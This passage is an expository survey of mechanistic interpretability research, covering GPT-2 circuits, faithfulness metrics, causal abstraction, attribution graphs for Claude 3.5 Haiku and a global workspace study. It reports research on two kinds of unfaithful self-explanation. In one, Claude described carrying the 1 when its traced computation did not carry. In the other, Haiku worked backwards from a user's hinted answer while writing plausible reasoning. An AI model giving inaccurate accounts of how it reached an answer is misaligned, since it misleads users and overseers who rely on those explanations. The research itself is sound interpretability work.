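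Patching showed which heads mattered, and further experiments tested what they did. When the researchers fed names through a name mover's weights, the same name came out among the five most likely tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also found that the early heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, rather than the name itself. Patching in outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping the positions did less than 8% as much.

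### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what all the sentences share, such as that a name should come next. Let F(C) be the average logit difference with only the circuit C intact, and F(M) the average for the whole model. Faithfulness here means behavioural faithfulness, and it requires F(C) to be close to F(M). They differed by 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance on this measure.

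A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and requires

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every K. This was a practical worry, because knocking out all three name movers had reduced the logit difference by only 5%, thanks to the backups.

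The circuit did well when K was a random set of heads or a whole group. But when the researchers added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, most of the original logit difference. The circuit passed the minimality test, which requires each head to make a difference once some other set of heads is missing. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some contributed little more.

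A simpler circuit without the backups or negative name movers scored within 0.1 of the whole model, closer than the full circuit did. By faithfulness alone, it was the better circuit. Tests with random sets K showed that it was less complete, although the search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues also predicted from their explanation that mentioning Mary twice would cause errors, because the model detects repeated names. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead lowered the figure to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the prediction could easily have failed.

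### Five principles from neuroscience

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for reasoning from experiments to mechanisms, based on problems that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers share. They mention the GPT-2 circuit only briefly, but it is a good case to try the principles on.

One principle is to treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can read information about a task from a population of neurons even after excluding every neuron that is individually selective for that information. Wang and colleagues chose to study attention heads and did not analyse the layers of ordinary units between them. The model still did well without any single one of these layers except the first, but it failed when all the later ones were removed together,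 so the heads are only part of the mechanism.

Circuits made of smaller parts also have problems. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as heads and layers, are consistent across inputs but overlap heavily between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from input to input.

The GPT-2 explanation does better on the second principle, the warning about probes that a system may not use the information it contains. Researchers can decode the category of an object someone is looking at from brain scans of many visual areas, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise the object. When Wang and colleagues changed the position information in GPT-2, the output changed, which is good evidence that the model uses that information.

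Hu and colleagues' third principle is that showing a part matters does not show what it does, which is also the lesson of the Donkey Kong transistors. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after a permanent lesion there, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so it exaggerates how much singing depends on the silenced region itself.

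Ablation in a language model can also mislead in the opposite direction, because later components may compensate for the missing one within the same run, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that part of this effect comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. If one head's contribution disappears, the rescaling can enlarge what remains. In one Pythia model they ablated a head in the last attention layer, where only LayerNorm could compensate, and still saw some repair. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does little, and self-repair does not always mean that the model has a backup component.

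The fourth principle concerns how the parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both hemispheres of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere, its predictive activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Apparently, either hemisphere can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

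Knocking out GPT-2's name movers is like silencing one hemisphere, because the backups preserve the behaviour. The search for the worst set K is an attempt to find the equivalent of silencing both. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Their diagram must therefore be missing some of the ways the heads depend on one another.

Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across models and conditions. They cite work by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who found that the algorithm a circuit implements often persists during training and in larger models, even when different heads carry it out.

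The number of heads is less stable. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to look for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five other models with the same design, which differed from one another only in their random starting points, needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on the task. These counts are far below 26 because the test covers only the heads that carry the answer, not those that help to work it out. The counts also depend on how reliably patching has to change the answer. Under a stricter threshold, one model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training.

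### What the faithfulness score depends on

Hu and colleagues add that every inference about a mechanism depends on how it is measured. The 87% score, for example, depends on which parts of the model researchers ablate. Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same GPT-2 circuit in several reasonable ways and got much higher scores when they ablated individual connections between components. The median was well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

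Replacing activations with values from a single three-name sentence, rather than an average over many, gave lower scores. Ablating heads at every position in the text, rather than only where the circuit did not use them, also gave lower scores.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 89% of the model's. But if we first calculate a percentage for each sentence, we get 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found much higher scores with the second, and also found that scores varied widely between sentences. The circuit matches the model fairly well on average but badly on many individual sentences.

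Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is partly a choice of task. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Replacing activations with averages preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. They illustrated this with tiny transformers that other researchers had built from known programs. Three automatic methods of finding circuits had seemed to miss part of the correct answer for these networks, but only because the answer assumed a different kind of ablation from the one the methods used. When the ablations matched, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

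This makes the 87% figure hard to interpret without a description of the test, but it doesn't refute the circuit. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names has a good reason to use averages. The variation between sentences is more worrying because it remains after the researcher has chosen which question to ask.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

If different tests can favour different circuits, perhaps a single test can accept several. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem, known as identifiability, in networks small enough to check every candidate. They distinguish two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did. In "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm and look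 for activations that correspond to its steps.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units, which they trained to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and returns 1 if either holds.

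For where-then-what, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For what-then-where, they tested just two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network, including some for each algorithm. All 159 passed the intervention test perfectly.

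Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to about 3,700. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

The totals probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a circuit with one useless extra connection counts as a separate circuit, and XOR has only four basic input combinations that could rule out an explanation. Still, the two algorithms passed the same test on the same network. This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network has one true explanation, or at least for anyone who hopes to identify it with these tests. Choosing the smallest circuit would not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and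 they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

### Rival circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 itself. They trained a program to choose connections that could identify the indirect object with all other connections set to zero. They ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Both chose the correct name every time. They eventually found 20 good circuits, and even one with just three connections, none of which was indispensable.

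They argue that several circuits each support the task while the model is running normally, unlike the backup heads, which take over only after an ablation.

The evidence for that last claim seems weaker. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. But removing the first circuit left all but 96 of the second circuit's connections in place. If the second circuit did the same job independently in the intact model, we might expect the model to keep working. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the connections outside it are switched off. In the latter case, the search may have assembled a circuit that the model does not normally use in that form.

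Other studies of language models report several circuits for one task, but reach different conclusions about how much the circuits differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that differed in structure but had the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) combined seven analysis choices and concluded that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence is high. If that holds generally, researchers may get more stable explanations by studying tasks that a model does well.

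### Causal abstraction

Researchers who start with an algorithm need to define what it means for a network to implement it. They usually use causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks from work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. It requires a map from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

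Suppose an algorithm for the GPT-2 task has one variable, v, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm outputs the other person. With "Mary and John" followed by "John gave", v is "second" and the output is "Mary". If we replace v with its value from a sentence where the first person gives something, the output should become "John". To test the network, researchers find the part of its activations that supposedly encodes v, replace it with the same part from the other sentence, and check whether the network also outputs "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

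The variable may not correspond to particular units, so researchers first use a reversible function φ to rewrite a layer's activations h in new coordinates. If h′ is the layer's activations on the other sentence, the new activations are

φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the coordinates for v taken from φ(h′))

Researchers usually search for φ with a training program and require it to be linear, in effect a rotation, although the definition does not require linearity.

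Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- some setting of each layer's activations would produce each possible output; and
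- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The proof requires that the activations still identify the input. A complicated enough φ can therefore compute whatever value the algorithm would have computed from that input, and can map each replacement value to activations that happen to produce the right output. φ then does the computing, and the network supplies little more than a record of the input.

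Sutter and colleagues then showed that a training program can find such maps in practice. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible φ, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, none of which could do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. As training went on, a simpler φ was enough for perfect alignment. This suggests that training makes something like v easier to find in the activations, though accuracy alone would not show it.

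### Responses to the problem

The most obvious response is to restrict φ to linear functions. This prevents the trivial result, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they encode some things non-linearly. A linear map would miss those, while a more flexible one might appear to reveal a variable that the network never computes. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. Researchers can at least report how complicated a map they needed, and whether an equally complicated one works on a random network.

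Other papers suggest more criteria. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* proposes that a circuit should be consistent across inputs and specific to its task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes stability as a criterion, because replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can considerably change the circuit found. These tests could eliminate many weak candidates but would not necessarily leave only one, since two rival circuits might both be stable.

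He and colleagues make it possible to settle narrower claims. Someone who claims that "some set of at most three heads carries the answer" doesn't need that set to be unique. They define D* as the information that each experiment provides, on average, against the closest alternative network for which the claim is false. Establishing the claim with error probability α then takes an average of at least

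ln(1/α) / D*

experiments. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, that is about 300. If D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. This happens, for example, when researchers observe only the outputs of two networks that compute the same function in different ways. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims about circuits. The price is that such a claim says much less than Wang and colleagues' account of what each group of heads does.

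Chen and colleagues would accept several explanations and treat each circuit as one valid realisation of the task. Méloux and colleagues also consider this option and point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. The comparison holds only if the explanations predict the same result for every experiment. If two accounts of GPT-2 predict different results from disabling the same head, at least one of them is wrong about that head, however well both fit the earlier tests.

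In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an explanation without stating what it is. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They check whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own original more than those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

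They first tried this on hand-built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that sorted the list scored an average of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with networks that looked for duplicates by counting. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

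If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But models in the same family might have similar activations because they share a design and training data, even if they use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva also need to know a model's circuit before they can change the components outside it. If GPT-2 has several circuits for the task, the score may depend on which one they start with.

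## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Researchers can also study a commercial model directly, instead of explaining a small one and hoping the explanation carries over. A team at Anthropic did this in March 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, released the previous October. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model handled tasks ranging from rhyming to medical questions. One of the simplest was the sum 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and gives more detail about the sum.

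### How the researchers traced the steps

Features usually don't correspond to single units, so the team trained a second network, called a transcoder, that computes with features in place of the model's layers of ordinary units. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace that step of the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had used transcoders to trace circuits in 2024.

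Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The researchers call it a cross-layer transcoder because each feature reads the activations at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. It was trained to reproduce the layers' outputs accurately while keeping few features active at once.

Replacing the original layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that only roughly copies the original. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) from the original model. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an activation, they also add the missing amount as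 an "error node". These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of the corrected replacement affect one another on that prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. The arrow from one feature to another has the strength

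A = a × w

where a is the first feature's activation and w is the weight of the connection between them on this prompt. A feature activates if its incoming arrows add up to more than its threshold. Suppose a feature for "6 + 9" has a threshold of 2. If "ends in 6" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2, and if "ends in 9" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1. The total of 2.2 is enough to activate the feature, but neither contribution would be enough alone.

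Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers name the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

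The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene on Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues change a group of features, usually to the negative of their original values, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They settled the features' names and groups before measuring the effects.

### Two paths to 95

The features used in addition were unusually easy to identify because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which sums activated each feature at the equals sign. A feature for the approximate total appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for the last digits of the two numbers appears as a grid.

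For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum. Features such as "add something near 57" activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates "the sum is near 92". Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

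The researchers call features such as "6 + 9" lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs an intermediate step of this kind, though not necessarily a lookup table, because a single feature that read both numbers directly could not reliably detect when they add up to 5, for example. Its total input would be one amount for the first number plus another for the second. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore have the same sum as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four amounts. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both took the feature over its threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would too, even though neither adds up to 5.

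The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, while the features for "near 92" stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers disrupted the size path but didn't affect the last-digit path.

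The graph therefore predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. The test was also fairly lenient, because the researchers generally changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect.

Some of the best evidence came from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in a list of academic citations, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume was from 1960, so the correct year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Nobody chose the feature's label with citations in mind, so it could easily have been wrong there.

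### Claude's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method that schools teach, saying it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. When the researchers traced the sum again in this chat format, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying.

The graph is incomplete, so the carrying may have happened somewhere the researchers couldn't see, but the interventions make this less likely. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the sum of the ones, so damaging the last-digit path should disturb the rest of the answer, yet the estimate of "near 92" hardly changed. Claude's account was partly right, since both methods look up 6 + 9, but it left out the estimate and included carrying, for which there is no evidence.

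According to the researchers, the model learned to add and learned to describe addition separately. Training adjusted the weights until they produced correct sums, by whatever method worked. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. Apparently nothing in training made the two agree. We shouldn't call the reply a lie, because there is no evidence that the model had any information about its own method to conceal.

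The mismatch is a good reason not to accept a model's description of its method without other evidence, but it does not show that such descriptions are always wrong. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Haiku wrote out its reasoning for a problem involving the square root of 0.64, and the graph indicated that it did calculate the square root of 64. A harder version required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot work out directly, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, so Haiku worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently led to the new one.

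Both pieces of reasoning would look plausible to a reader who didn't check the cosine. But changing the hint was enough to reveal the difference, even without the graph. Tests like this only require access to the model's answers, so people outside the company can run them too.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate informally that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. An arbitrary answer from Haiku may therefore be harder to trace than its answer to 36 + 59.

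Error nodes are part of the problem. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, roughly the share of the layers' output that the features failed to reproduce. An error node affects other nodes, but nobody can say what it represents or what caused it. In one case, the model refused a deliberately misspelled request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find where the refusal came from.

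Attention is a bigger gap for some tasks. The graphs take the original attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. The method would have similar trouble with the GPT-2 circuit, where the main question is why the name-mover heads attend to Mary instead of John.

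The features can also give the right outputs by different steps from those the original model uses. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. This mismatch is a failure of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, and it makes long chains of steps in a graph less trustworthy than short ones.

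Finally, each graph explains one output for one prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 does not show how the model adds 48 + 27 or any other pair. The researchers could look beyond single sums because they had plotted the features over all 10,000 sums. They found, for instance, that features for "a number ending in 5" receive input from "7 + 8" as well as "6 + 9". They could not do this as easily for other skills. In their study of rhyming poems, the model appeared to choose a rhyming word before it began the line, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

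### Why the researchers call it biology

Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, because both are simple to describe yet produce intricate mechanisms that nobody designed. They compare their tools to a microscope and features to cells, although they caution that a cell is much more clearly defined than a feature. Their case studies are "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism occurs in certain contexts without showing how common it is.

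The comparison with biology also applies to method. The researchers wanted to look at the model with as few assumptions as possible because they doubted that they could guess its mechanisms in advance. For example, they began the poetry study expecting Haiku to improvise each rhyme at the end of the line, but the graph changed their minds. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode extended the analogy. They expect the study of AI models to need different levels of description for different purposes, just as biology needs molecular biology, ecology and others.

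This seems a reasonable way to start on a system we have no general theory of, and it requires much less than the proofs and formulas researchers produced for the small adding networks. But a biologist who found an unusual organ in one frog would examine other frogs before describing the species, and the equivalent here is to trace many prompts and many models.

### Replications, extensions and criticisms

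Other groups soon rebuilt the method for models that anyone can download, and by August 2025 people had made over 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. Some of the original findings held up. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku had activated features for Texas and then for Austin, and had also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, did the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the Haiku case studies with ordinary units instead of transcoder features and got similar results, which suggests that the transcoder did not create everything the researchers found.

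Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* was a harder test, because other researchers had already explained the mechanism it studied. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. The transcoder's features were sensible, but many responded only to a narrow range of years, and the resulting account differed somewhat from the earlier one. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

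Researchers have also tried to address the method's limitations. In July 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a way to include attention in the graphs, and Neuronpedia (2026) offers a tool that traces attention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce manual grouping of features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text, but still relied on human experts to work out the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended it to FLUX.1, which generates images. In that model, transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs about as accurately as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurately.

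The most relevant criticism for 36 + 59 is that the lookup table may be partly a product of the transcoder. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much as the small adding network does with circles. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge in their joint review that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. A smooth curve might then appear as many separate table entries.

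Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are largely compatible, and that the features they found show coarse and fine versions of the trigonometric method. They also found features the trigonometric account doesn't cover, such as one for numbers that start with 95. The interventions on 36 + 59 don't show which account is right, because on either one we would expect damage to the information about last digits to change the last digit and leave the approximate size alone. Neither account includes carrying, so Claude's description of its method would be wrong on both.

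A second criticism is that the cross-layer design can hide a network's intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a report on a one-week project, describes a transcoder applied to a small logical network whose steps were already known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this, since skipping the intermediate steps requires fewer features. The project's evidence of the same problem in real language models is only preliminary.

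Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in their 18-layer model. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce one another over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not show this. Cross-layer graphs are easier to read largely because their paths are shorter, averaging 2.3 steps in one comparison, against 3.7 for separate transcoders. The model may still take some of the missing steps, so Haiku's route from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5" could be longer than its graph shows.

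These replications mostly used small language models, with 4 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about how newer commercial models add. Anthropic has tried other methods on later versions of Claude. In one study, listed in May 2026 on RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the company's interpretability posts, researchers trained Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. Such translations would be much easier to read than an attribution graph, but given the case of the carried 1, researchers would want to check them by changing the activations they describe.

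## Global workspace theory applied to a language model

Jonas and Kording thought that neuroscience's methods would have worked better on the microprocessor with a theory of what to look for. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used such a theory, the global workspace theory of consciousness, to look for a counterpart of the workspace in Claude.

The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988 to explain why people have access to so little of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts a plan for where to shop, which people can describe, with the control of posture and breathing, which mostly happens without their knowledge. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace,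 which broadcasts it to the other processes. Someone who consciously recognises a friend in a crowd can say her name, wave, or remember owing her money, because the processes for speech, movement and memory all receive the same information. The workspace holds little at a time, so processes compete for it.

Baars took the idea partly from artificial intelligence, where some early systems had independent programs share information on a "blackboard". Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits much of the new study's inspiration to a later version of the theory, about neurons, by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux. In that version, information enters the workspace by "ignition", a sudden, all-or-none amplification of one interpretation of the input.

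### Finding the words a model could say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the fact that people can report what they are conscious of. They looked for representations that dispose a model to say particular words, then tested whether those representations had the other properties of a workspace.

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the list into logits for the next token. The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ would affect the final layer:

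J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the weights that produce the logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, called its J-lens vector. This is the direction in which a small change to the stream raises that token's logit fastest, on average.

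Averaging keeps effects that hold across contexts and weakens or cancels those that don't. If a push raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in half the texts and does nothing in the rest, its average effect is 1. If it raises the logit by 2 in half the texts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual output step, which gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

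The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could add up to any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that are sums of positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. The closest such sum to an activation is its J-space component. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

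### Reading the J-space and changing it

Some of the evidence comes only from reading activations. The researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by "seven". Telling a model to ignore a topic produced fewer words about it in these readings than telling it to concentrate on the topic, but more than not mentioning it.

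The lists made little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they gave only the next token. In the layers between, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

Like any probe, the J-lens could pick up information that the model does not use, so the researchers also intervened. In the spider example, they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the stream and left everything else alone. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet and Opus and 54% in Haiku. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the effect did not come from some "8" already contained in the "spider" vector.

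A workspace should make the same information available for many purposes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, Sonnet gave the answer for China each time. But across 16 types of question, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but no number swaps did.

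The theory also implies that routine processing should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. Sonnet then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages.

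In another test, Sonnet continued a text with fixed-width lines. It broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Sonnet for the line length, numbers appeared in the lists, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

Finally, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version of this ablation, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, but Sonnet could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

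### Broadcast in a network where every layer shares one stream

A transformer's design could produce some of these results without anything like a workspace. Every layer can read whatever earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so in a weak sense the network broadcasts everything. The researchers therefore had to compare the J-space with the stream's other contents to show that it is special.

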